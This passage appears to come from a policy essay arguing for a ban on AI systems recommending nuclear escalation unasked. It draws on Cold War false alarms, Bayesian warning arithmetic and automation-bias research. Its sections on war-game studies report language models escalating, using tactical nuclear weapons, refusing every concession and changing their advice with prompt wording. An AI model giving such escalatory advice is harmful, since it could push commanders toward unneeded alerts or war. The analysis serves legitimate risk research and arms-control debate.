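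A little arithmetic shows when such an exchange dies out. Suppose that one step by South leads North's system to advise *a* steps in reply, and one step by North leads South's system to advise *b* steps. Officers on each side follow a share *f* of the advice. After one full round, a single step has turned into

*a* × *b* × *f*² steps.

The exchange fades if the result is below 1, but if it is above 1, each round is bigger than the last until somebody stops it. If *a* and *b* are both 1.2, each system slightly overreacts. When officers follow 90 percent of the advice, the result is about 1.17 and the crisis grows. When they follow half of it, the result is 0.36 and the crisis is nearly over after two or three rounds. The officers' willingness to refuse counts twice because each round passes through both headquarters.

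People can produce the same spiral without software, as Europe's armies did when they mobilised against one another in 1914, but software makes it faster. The American strategist Thomas Schelling analysed how fear of being struck first can push rivals into a war neither wants. War on the Rocks applies his ideas to AI, arguing that greater speed and shorter deliberation create new routes to unintended escalation. Under the ban, North's general would still learn that the submarines had sailed. But someone on the staff would have to think of dispersing the bombers and argue for it, and a colleague might suggest telephoning South instead.

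The ban would therefore slow the loop but might not break it. It would do some good even if only one state adopted it, since every round has to pass through that state's own officers. A state could keep to the rule without knowing whether its rival did, which makes the rule more suitable as a minimum red line.

### What the ban would cost

Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Joe Biden's National Security Council staff, argues in ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI* that AI could detect an attack sooner, combine intelligence faster and recommend options. He says even a few minutes would matter a lot to a president.

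Most of those minutes would come from faster detection and analysis, which the ban does not restrict. In Blair's timeline, STRATCOM's commander has about a minute to brief the President and recommend a response. A machine that recommended a response without being asked could save only part of that minute, and an officer could save much of the same time by asking the machine for options.

Critics' strongest example is a bomber base that a missile from an enemy submarine could reach in a few minutes. If crews wait until someone asks the system for a recommendation, the bombers may be destroyed before they take off. Commanders can avoid that delay with standing orders that send crews to their aircraft on an alarm that carries no recommendation. People will at least have debated those orders in calm conditions, but a false alarm could still trigger them, as one did in June 1980.

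Failing to react to a real attack could be far worse than a needless alert. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the optimists' view that AI would reduce both false positives and false negatives, and that a missed attack makes a first strike more likely to succeed. The ban does not cover detection, so an AI that detects more real attacks could still report them. The remaining risk is that commanders see the report but fail to raise readiness in time, when unrequested advice would have prompted them to do so.

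The trade can be written down. As before, *p* is the probability of attack, *L* the loss from being unready for a real one, and *N* the cost of a needless alert. Let *m* be the chance that, in a real attack, commanders fail to act in time for want of the advice. Let *w* be the chance that, with no attack coming, the advice leads them into a needless alert. The ban is worth having when

(1 − *p*) × *w* × *N* > *p* × *m* × *L*.

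Nobody knows the true values, but invented ones show what the disagreement is about. Suppose the chance of attack in a crisis is 1 percent, *m* is 5 percent and *w* is 10 percent. The ban is then the better choice unless being unready is more than about 200 times as bad as a needless alert. *L* covers only the damage that readiness would have prevented, while *N* includes the risk that the alert itself starts a war. Whether *L* could be that much larger than *N* depends on the state's forces. A state with submarines hidden at sea can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so its *L* is smaller than that of a state that depends on missiles in silos. Lin similarly argues that the risks of nuclear AI in general cannot be judged apart from the forces it serves, and that a state without vulnerable silo missiles would have no need to launch them on warning.

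The promise that humans keep the underlying information is weaker than it sounds, because machines may have already assembled that information. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader, who is in the loop but has nothing else to go on. If engineers removed the recommendation, the leader would still depend on information assembled by machines. Shanahan adds that AI in ordinary sensors, intelligence systems and networks outside NC3 may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

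As a partial remedy, participants in Saltini's exercises suggested keeping separate early-warning systems that do not all draw on the same AI-processed data. Commanders lose little from a ban on AI advice whether or not they have such systems, but those without them gain less from it, because the AI's descriptions can influence them almost as much as its advice.

The Heritage Foundation argues that nuclear strategy is mainly about anticipating how an adversary will respond in situations with few precedents. If AI can do that better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use it. The ban preserves nearly all of this benefit. Planners could use a model to predict how China might react to each option. The model could also flag, without being asked, that a rival would probably interpret dispersal as preparation to attack, but it could not then recommend the dispersal.

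Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, raises a harder version of the objection. He would take a self-driving Waymo over an average human driver every time, and he expects AI to outdo sleep-deprived young analysts within five or ten years. If so, a ban would keep the better adviser from giving its advice first. Vaddi answers that using nuclear weapons is a political decision that should reflect a president's own experience and feelings. That is a good reason to keep the launch decision human, but it is less persuasive about moving bombers, which is partly a technical matter.

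A stronger answer is that nobody could establish which adviser was better. Engineers can assess self-driving cars by counting crashes over millions of trips, but nuclear crises are too few and too different for that, so a machine's record in exercises would have to stand in for a record in real crises. Two excellent systems could also keep the loop between North and South going, since the loop does not depend on false data. A good enough adviser might foresee the loop and recommend restraint. If someone could reliably demonstrate that, the case for the ban would weaken, and states would have reason to review it.

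Some states might want machines in control of nuclear launches because it would frighten their rivals. A threat to attack a nuclear power with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite retaliation. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins because the other driver knows the first can no longer swerve. Handing a launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat credible in the same way. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that the Soviet Perimeter system was defensive, but that a state could use automation to protect a conquest.

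They had tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked anyway, and said whether they would support the NATO attack. They then read a version in which Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Putin kept control of the launch in one variant, while in the other AI would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Members of the public saw one variant each, and Members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

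| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Was the automated threat more believable than the human-controlled one? | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference: 39.1% against 38.5% |
| Did it make people less willing to defy Russia? | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Not significantly | Yes: support for defiance was about 9 points lower |
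| Did it make an accidental launch seem likelier? | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

Participants in the first experiment were told explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. The later experiments dropped that sentence, which made them harder tests. Making the threat explicit had a clear effect whether a person or a machine controlled the weapon. In the first experiment, it raised the share who thought nuclear use likely from 35 to 56 percent. The added effect of automation was less consistent, and was weakest on credibility among the MPs, who have the most direct influence on policy. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have backed down because they felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or because an unprecedented machine threat would be easier to explain to voters.

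These results concern automated launch, and most of the effect should disappear when a machine only advises. A commander can still refuse a recommendation, so the state has not given up control of the decision. The rival also cannot see the advice, whereas respondents in the experiments read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A state could announce that its software would urge an alert as soon as NATO aircraft took off, but Schwartz and Horowitz did not test such a threat. They do not recommend automated launch systems, and they suggest international limits on AI in NC3 as one way to remove the temptation to adopt them.

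### Why this line and not another

The narrowest alternative is to ban only launch decisions made by machines. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed something close to this in 2024. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy in the Biden White House, defends it in the ChinaTalk discussion. He wants AI throughout NC3, especially in early warning, and would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the President. He also thinks the Pentagon has reason to be wary of drawing red lines anywhere else, because he expects automation to bring large military advantages.

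The broadest proposal, from Harvard and US Army War College researchers, is in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). It would forbid AI to make launch decisions, even under human oversight, and would either ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or tightly constrain it. Saltini proposes a moratorium on high-risk models, and Lin prefers to judge each use on its merits. The table applies all of these approaches to three outputs.

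| Line | Unrequested advice to disperse bombers | The same advice, when an officer asks | Classifying a missile launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on machine launch decisions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ban on autonomous escalation recommendations | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ban on all AI advice about nuclear use | Forbidden, if dispersal counts as nuclear strategy | Forbidden on the same condition | Allowed |
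| Saltini's moratorium | Forbidden to high-risk models for now | Forbidden to high-risk models for now | Probably allowed |
| Lin's case-by-case approach | Each state decides | Each state decides | Each state decides |

A ban on machines making launch decisions would require less of states than any other fixed line, so there is a fair case for treating it as the minimum. Lin's automated chain is the best argument against stopping there. A state could comply fully while machines recommended every alert and did everything else up to the leader's final yes or no. A ban on autonomous escalation recommendations would have to include the launch ban and extend it to lesser steps, since it would make no sense to bar a machine from advising dispersal but let it order dispersal.

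Even McGuire would probably accept a ban on fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems, because the value of the norm may exceed the small military benefit of having them. By the same test, a ban on unrequested advice is a good option for a state with survivable forces and an independent source of warning, because that state would give up little. The case is less clear for a state that relies on silo missiles and short warning.

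A ban on all AI advice would close loopholes left by a narrower ban on unrequested advice. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders under pressure will receive menus of options generated by algorithms, with no room for more creative solutions. Only the broad ban would prohibit a menu that an officer had requested. But it would also forbid the forecasts that the Heritage Foundation wants, and perhaps some planning software that militaries already use. States that might agree to give up unrequested advice would be much less likely to give up all AI advice.

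Saltini's moratorium would cover systems based on their technology as well as their function. She scores a model on qualities such as transparency, reliability and the range of tasks it can handle, then considers where in NC3 it would be used and how much autonomy it would have. Suggesting courses of action during a crisis counts as high impact, one level below autonomous retaliation. The moratorium would keep the riskiest models, such as large language models, out of the most sensitive functions until they became "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks were resolved.

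A ban on AI models until they are fully interpretable would cover some uses that the narrower ban permits, such as identifying targets or preparations for a launch. But it could miss an older program that follows written rules and recommends an alert unasked, even though that advice could also contribute to a cycle of two states' systems reacting to each other. The ban might never end, because developers may never make the models fully interpretable, or it might end while that cycle is still possible. The narrower ban covers unrequested escalation advice from any system, so it doesn't require agreement on which models are risky.

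Lin would have policymakers ask whether mistakes would be minor, whether a similar commercial use exists, whether people have time to review the output and can check it against the truth, whether the rest of the system works without the AI, and whether a failure can be contained. The more often the answer is yes, the better the case for using AI. Unrequested advice to raise an alert fails most of these tests. The stakes are high, there is no close commercial equivalent, reviewers have little time, and nobody can check a judgment about a rival's intentions until the crisis is over. However, the rest of the system might work without the AI, and a commander can sometimes reverse an alert before it does harm.

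Lin's criteria and the red line lead to the same conclusion on the central case, but they differ on whether to settle the matter in advance. Case-by-case judgment can adapt as the technology improves, and it avoids forbidding a use that turns out to be safe. But the officials making the judgment may face a rival who seems to be pulling ahead, which is when they are most likely to persuade themselves to make an exception. Lin prefers self-restraint mainly because he considers agreements on nuclear AI impossible to verify. That is a serious objection to a treaty that depends on mutual trust, but it has less force against a rule that a state might adopt for its own safety.

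No government has adopted this line, but a published proposal by Kimball, head of the American advocacy group the Arms Control Association, comes close. He wants nuclear states to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, though he does not specify whether advice would count as an action. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration adopted at the Vatican in July, is looser. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that its supporters want a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations. That phrase could cover unrequested advice, but treaty drafters would have to state this explicitly.

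Governments' silence is weak evidence that they would refuse. McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea odd, yet a version of the promise appeared in official policy the next year. He thinks it got through partly because they had bigger concerns. Something similar may be true now. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than other military uses. Officials will find it easier to give up unrequested advice before their commanders depend on it.

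## How often warning systems and AI models get it wrong

Supporters of a ban assume that machines will sometimes advise a higher alert when no attack is coming. No government has published a record of such advice, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of false alarms from missile-warning systems, a few documents about a Soviet computer program that scored the danger of war, and recent experiments in which language models play national leaders or advise them.

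### False alarms, 1979 to 1983

Most of the American record comes from two investigations for Congress, one by Hart and Goldwater and the other a General Accounting Office audit, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) add detail about which forces moved. The table lists the alarms that reached a threat assessment conference, the stage at which senior commanders join the call.

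| Date | What the system reported | Cause | Forces that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A missile from a submarine | A radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit | None mentioned |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack | Simulated attack data entered the live computers | Ten fighters and the President's flying command post took off, without the President |
| 15 March 1980 | Four missiles from a submarine, one apparently heading for the United States | The launches were real, but they were Soviet training shots | Bomber command raised its readiness, and a flying command post began to roll |
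| 3 June 1980 | Missiles from submarines, then ICBMs | A faulty chip | Bomber and tanker crews started their engines, and the Pacific flying command post took off |
| 6 June 1980 | ICBMs | The same chip, during a test to find the fault | Bomber and tanker crews started their engines again |

In November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data crossed into the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The usual account is that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive considers a distortion.

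In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip at NORAD caused Strategic Air Command's screens to show 2 attacking missiles and then 200. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of attacking missiles, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The chip was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's results after the computers had analysed the data. The sensors had detected nothing unusual.

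One of these alarms came within a minute of reaching the President. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told a colleague that his military assistant had woken him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. The Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Newspapers were told at the time that the November warning had not been urgent enough to pass to top officials. That alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger."

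Far more warnings were resolved at lower levels of review. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous. Officers held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. The senators counted four of those cases that went on to a threat assessment conference, while GAO, which included 6 June, counted five. None was an attack. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that faulty equipment also sent out false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of this before June 1980.

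The investigators disagreed about how serious the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the error, and they thought sending the crews to their aircraft was prudent. GAO wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Both judgments can be right. A launch was still many steps away, but the alarms had already changed the readiness of nuclear forces, which is the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

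NORAD changed the format of its test messages and built a separate $16 million site for testing software. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. These changes dealt with the known faults, but by 1985 GAO found that false events "have not stopped."

The best-known Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when computers at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow, reported that the United States had launched one ICBM and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of missile engines. Soviet forces are not known to have changed their readiness in response. The public account depends heavily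 on what Petrov and his former commander said years afterwards, so it is less reliable than the American record, which investigators compiled within months.

Better software would help with some of these errors more than others. A program trained on many examples might have recognised the sunlight or the falling rocket body. It could have done little about the faulty chip of June 1980, which would have garbled the results of even a perfect analysis. A program at Strategic Air Command that relied on NORAD's messages would have received a report of 200 missiles and might well have recommended readying the bombers. One that also read the sensors directly could have detected that the messages and the sensor data disagreed, as the officers did.

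### What a warning is worth

The chance that a warning is true depends on how often the system errs and on how likely an attack was in the first place. Let *p* be the chance that an attack begins in a given hour, *d* the chance that the system detects it, and *f* the chance of a false warning in an hour without an attack. Then the share of warnings that are true is

*d* × *p* / [*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)].

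Suppose a hypothetical warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false warning in one hour out of 100,000, or about once every 11 years. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million per hour, or roughly one attack in 1,100 years. Only about 1 percent of the system's warnings would then be correct. The system is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that nearly all warnings occur in hours without one.

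In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 10,000 per hour, or about 3 percent over thirteen days, the length usually given for the Cuban missile crisis. At that hourly rate, the same warning from the same equipment would be right about 91 percent of the time.

| Situation | Chance of attack per hour | Chance of false warning per hour | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
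| Calm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, with ten times as many false warnings | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Crisis, with false warnings at the 1979–80 rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 25% |

Opponents of the ban can point to the second row, where war is a real possibility and a good warning system is usually right. Commanders may lose their bombers if they wait for someone to think of dispersing them. Opponents can also argue from the first row that if being unready for an attack is more than 99 times as bad as a needless alert, even a warning that is wrong 99 times out of 100 justifies a precautionary alert. Hart and Goldwater made much the same point when they defended the order to start the engines.

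Supporters can answer that the first row describes almost every day since 1945. A machine that recommended a higher alert whenever its sensors indicated an attack would nearly always be wrong to do so. It also could not determine from its sensors which row applied, because that depends on what the rival's leaders intend. Misjudging their intentions can outweigh any improvement in the equipment. If officials or software mistake a calm day for a crisis, they will treat a warning that has a 1 percent chance of being real as if it had a 91 percent chance.

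The table's second row also assumes that a crisis does not change the false-warning rate, which is doubtful. In a crisis, rival forces move more and may test or exercise more, which produces more unusual sensor readings to interpret. Commanders may also choose to accept more false reports to get warnings sooner, as STRATCOM's rules for regional warning allow. If false warnings become ten times as common, a crisis warning is no more likely to be real than false. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan also holds that officials might have reacted more strongly in 1979 and 1980 if relations with Moscow had been worse or a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time.

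The last row comes from the historical record. Four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months is one every 3,300 hours, about thirty times the illustrative rate. The Senate investigated those months because they were unusually bad, so the figure probably overstates the rate for the system as a whole. Even so, it suggests that a rate of 1 in 100,000 would be a considerable achievement.

An independent check can help more than a better sensor. Suppose a second system wrongly confirms only one false warning in a thousand. In calm conditions, a warning that passes both systems is then right about 91 percent of the time, the same as for a single system in the crisis. This holds only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. Software that merges their data into a single recommendation would keep the commander from seeing when the systems disagree, and any fault in the merging would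 affect the data from both.

### RYAN and the scoring of danger

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began RYAN, a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. The name came from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and the effort relied mainly on people. The Nuclear Museum describes Soviet officers abroad looking for signs of an attack, with a slogan about not missing the moment when the West was about to start a war. Trying to avoid false negatives in this way made false positives more likely. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* discusses East German secret police files that show a network tracking set "indicators" of attack. Soviet estimates of the likelihood of an attack peaked between 1982 and 1984.

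The computer model, VRYAN, was a separate part of this effort. It was meant to estimate the chance that the other side would attack, which the warning calculation needs but no sensor can measure. The main source on VRYAN is a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which reviewed secret American intelligence on the period. According to the board, a special KGB unit ran the program to measure the balance of strength between the two sides. It was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak by comparison that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified.

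The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979 and says that it used military, political and economic indicators, measured against American power fixed at 100. Its designers believed that the United States might be tempted to strike first if it ever gained decisive superiority. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's description of a "database of over 40,000 weighted elements." People had to choose those weights and could not check them against a real American first strike, so the model was only as good as its designers' theory that weakness invites attack. Officials made this worse by feeding it selective data, because a precise-looking score could make the leaders' existing fears seem better founded.

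VRYAN produced a descriptive score, but it came close to giving advice because its designers defined the score's danger point by what Soviet forces might do once it was reached. The score resembled a summary showing that a situation meets the criteria for a higher alert level. A rule that prohibited only explicit recommendations would probably have allowed it.

VRYAN's influence is harder to establish. The board judged that the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the scare. CIA (1997), a study of RYAN's origins, concluded that Soviet fears were largely genuine, and CIA historians believe that Soviet leaders wanted RYAN's data as early warning for a pre-emptive strike on new American missile sites. National Security Archive (2018) includes Soviet documents showing that worry about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff. It also stresses that little Soviet evidence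 exists beyond material from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected. The public documents do not connect any particular VRYAN score to a specific change in readiness.

There is good evidence that the program existed and was meant to warn leaders when to consider striking first, but only second-hand evidence that they relied on it. It is the nearest precedent for machine advice on readiness, but too uncertain to show what such advice does. The clearest lesson from 1983 may come from the American side, where the board credited the officers in charge of the Able Archer exercise with reducing the danger by doing nothing when they saw signs of a Soviet alert. A system that matched those signs to a pattern and advised a response would have pushed them to act.

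### Too few attacks to learn from

Countries often test missiles and send rockets into space, so engineers have plenty of satellite data for training a program to recognise a launch. They have no examples of a nuclear missile attack on a country with a warning system, and only a handful of nuclear crises, in which the leaders, weapons and technology were all different. A program can therefore learn to recognise a missile much more reliably than it can learn to recognise the start of a war.

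Ordinary measures of accuracy are nearly useless for programs that detect nuclear attacks. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every hour since warning systems came into service. To show that a program detects 99 percent of attacks, with the usual 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 300 attacks in a row without a miss. They can only get these from simulations, which show whether the program detects the kinds of attack the testers imagined, and an enemy would have every reason to attack differently.

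False warnings are easier to count, because there are many hours without an attack. But showing that the rate is below 1 per 100,000 hours, at the same confidence, would take about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a false warning. Engineers would have to leave the software unchanged throughout, or argue that each update made no difference. They could run several copies at once to shorten the test, but copies that watch the same events would make the same mistakes. Most of the 34 years would also be calm, so the test would provide little evidence of how the system behaves in a crisis.

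### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike missile-warning systems, language models learn from vast amounts of text and can give advice on almost anything, including nuclear alerts. Nobody has shown that any state uses one for advice on such alerts, so researchers test them in invented crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight invented nations, which chose from 27 actions over 14 turns, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, that are now long out of date. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

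Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and against copies of themselves, as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved at the same time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total.

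| Share of its games in which the model… | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The first row is the most relevant to the ban, though it received the least publicity. Alerts and other nuclear signals were nearly routine, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. The game offered eight possible concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one.

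GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain all of the difference. The result is still worrying because commanders would mostly have only minutes to act on advice about nuclear alerts.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. It comes closer to decision support because the models recommended a course of action to a real country's government. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend no escalation, or the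 threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model, but recommendations of actual use stayed below 2 percent. That is far less alarming than Payne's result, even though both studies tested GPT-5.2. When advising North Korea, the models made nuclear recommendations 31 percent of the time on average, compared with about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because some countries' doctrines rely on early nuclear threats.

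The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek switched in this way in 42 percent of cases.

Inconsistency is a bigger problem for unrequested advice than for requested advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once has a 20 percent chance of getting that recommendation. If the runs are independent, a system that reassesses the same situation every hour and alerts the commander whenever it reaches that answer has a 93 percent chance of doing so at least once in twelve hours. The commander would see the urgent message but not the runs that produced a different answer.

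### How much the games depend on their rules

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that held back while its opponent escalated therefore generally lost ground. Random accidents also made some nuclear moves more escalatory than the model had chosen. These accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, both times by escalating a move by GPT-5.2, which had chosen extreme action short of all-out war. The essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne still describes the model as willing to go that far.

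*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a very different result. In its games, two AI-controlled states had a border dispute and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. At first the states avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. The states used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson played only a few games and changed more than one feature of Payne's design, so they don't claim to know which change mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

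The wording of a prompt can affect a model's advice as much as the rules do. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Each model faced each situation 30 times in each of four languages. When the nation was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a launch in 40 percent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93 percent, while telling it to do so in Japanese lowered that figure to 37 percent. Five of the nine models advised launching most of the time in every language. But Touchent had designed the game so that launching guaranteed victory at no risk, and had told the models that their leaders expected them to win. The high launch rates show that the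 models followed that logic, but are little evidence of what they would advise where a rival could strike back.

Multiple-choice questions restrict the answers a model can give. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions. The original options did not include consulting allies or requesting more information. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than officers would be.

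Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object more broadly that games between language models are evidence about language models and tell us little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They expect models to escalate because the literature they learned from has much more about threats and resolve than about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily account for League and Dawson's first two games, in which the models found ways out of the crisis.

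Given these objections, neither the 95 percent figure nor the 8 to 23 percent range is a sound estimate of how often a military's system would give bad advice. The objections are less reassuring about the systems themselves, because any real system would also have instructions, a goal and a list of options written by people who might not know which phrase would change its advice. A military might well tell a model to settle a dispute on its own side's terms. Newer models have also replaced the ones in these studies, and they could be more cautious or less.

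None of the experiments tested whether a model would recommend escalation unasked, which is what the ban would prohibit. The researchers always asked the model for a decision or a recommendation. They could test this more directly by asking for something harmless, such as a summary of the night's intelligence, and counting how often the model added that nuclear forces should go on higher alert.

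## Whether people resist a machine's recommendation

Bad advice from a machine does harm only if somebody acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that more likely, while algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine has the better record, makes it less likely. The argument for the ban depends on the assumption that people under pressure will often follow the advice. Experiments provide less evidence for this than the ban's supporters might expect, partly because few of them test it directly.

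### Why people defer

An officer with a few minutes to respond to a warning cannot repeat an analysis that drew on hundreds of sensors. In practice, the officer can only accept the machine's conclusion or reject it on instinct. More time would help only if the officer had something to check the conclusion against.

People who receive a machine's recommendation may also have fewer colleagues to ask about it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes American units that used the Maven Smart System, a program for finding and identifying targets. Twenty people with Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the Iraq war. Cutting the staff that much removes most of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

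People defer more to a machine with a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine gives bad advice 10 percent of the time and officers catch half of it, so bad advice gets through 5 percent of the time. Engineers then cut the machine's error rate to 2 percent, but the officers relax and catch only a tenth of the errors, so bad advice still gets through 1.8 percent of the time. The machine's error rate has fallen by a factor of five, but the rate of uncaught errors has fallen by a factor of less than three.

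Language models add a further reason to defer. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders may mistake a model's fluent output for reasoned and even ethical judgment. Leaders may also treat the model as an agent that can bear responsibility, which lets them "off the moral hook".

Sometimes people defer to a machine because their organisation expects it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Established practice had favoured the automated settings.

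### How advice changes the default

A recommendation changes what a commander has to justify, even if it contains no new facts.

| | Data only | Data with advice |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | "Enemy bombers have left three bases" | The same report, plus "Disperse the bombers" |
| What the commander must justify | Dispersing | Not dispersing |
| What the log shows if the commander waits | A report received | A recommendation refused |

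Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This normally protects from blame a commander who waits for more evidence. Once the system's recommendation is on record, waiting looks like a decision to overrule it, and the commander loses some of that protection. A needless alert also becomes easier to excuse, because the system recommended it.

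The earlier threshold for raising an alert, *N* / (*N* + *L*), can show the effect, with *N* as the cost of a needless alert and *L* as the loss from being unready. Suppose advice multiplies the officer's personal cost of missing an attack by *k* and divides the personal cost of a needless alert by *k*. If those costs were originally in proportion to *L* and *N*, the officer's own threshold becomes

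*N* / (*N* + *k*² × *L*).

If *N* and *L* are equal, the threshold without advice is a 50 percent chance of attack. With *k* at 2, the officer would raise the alert at 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but a lower threshold is hard to avoid wherever officers' careers depend on the record.

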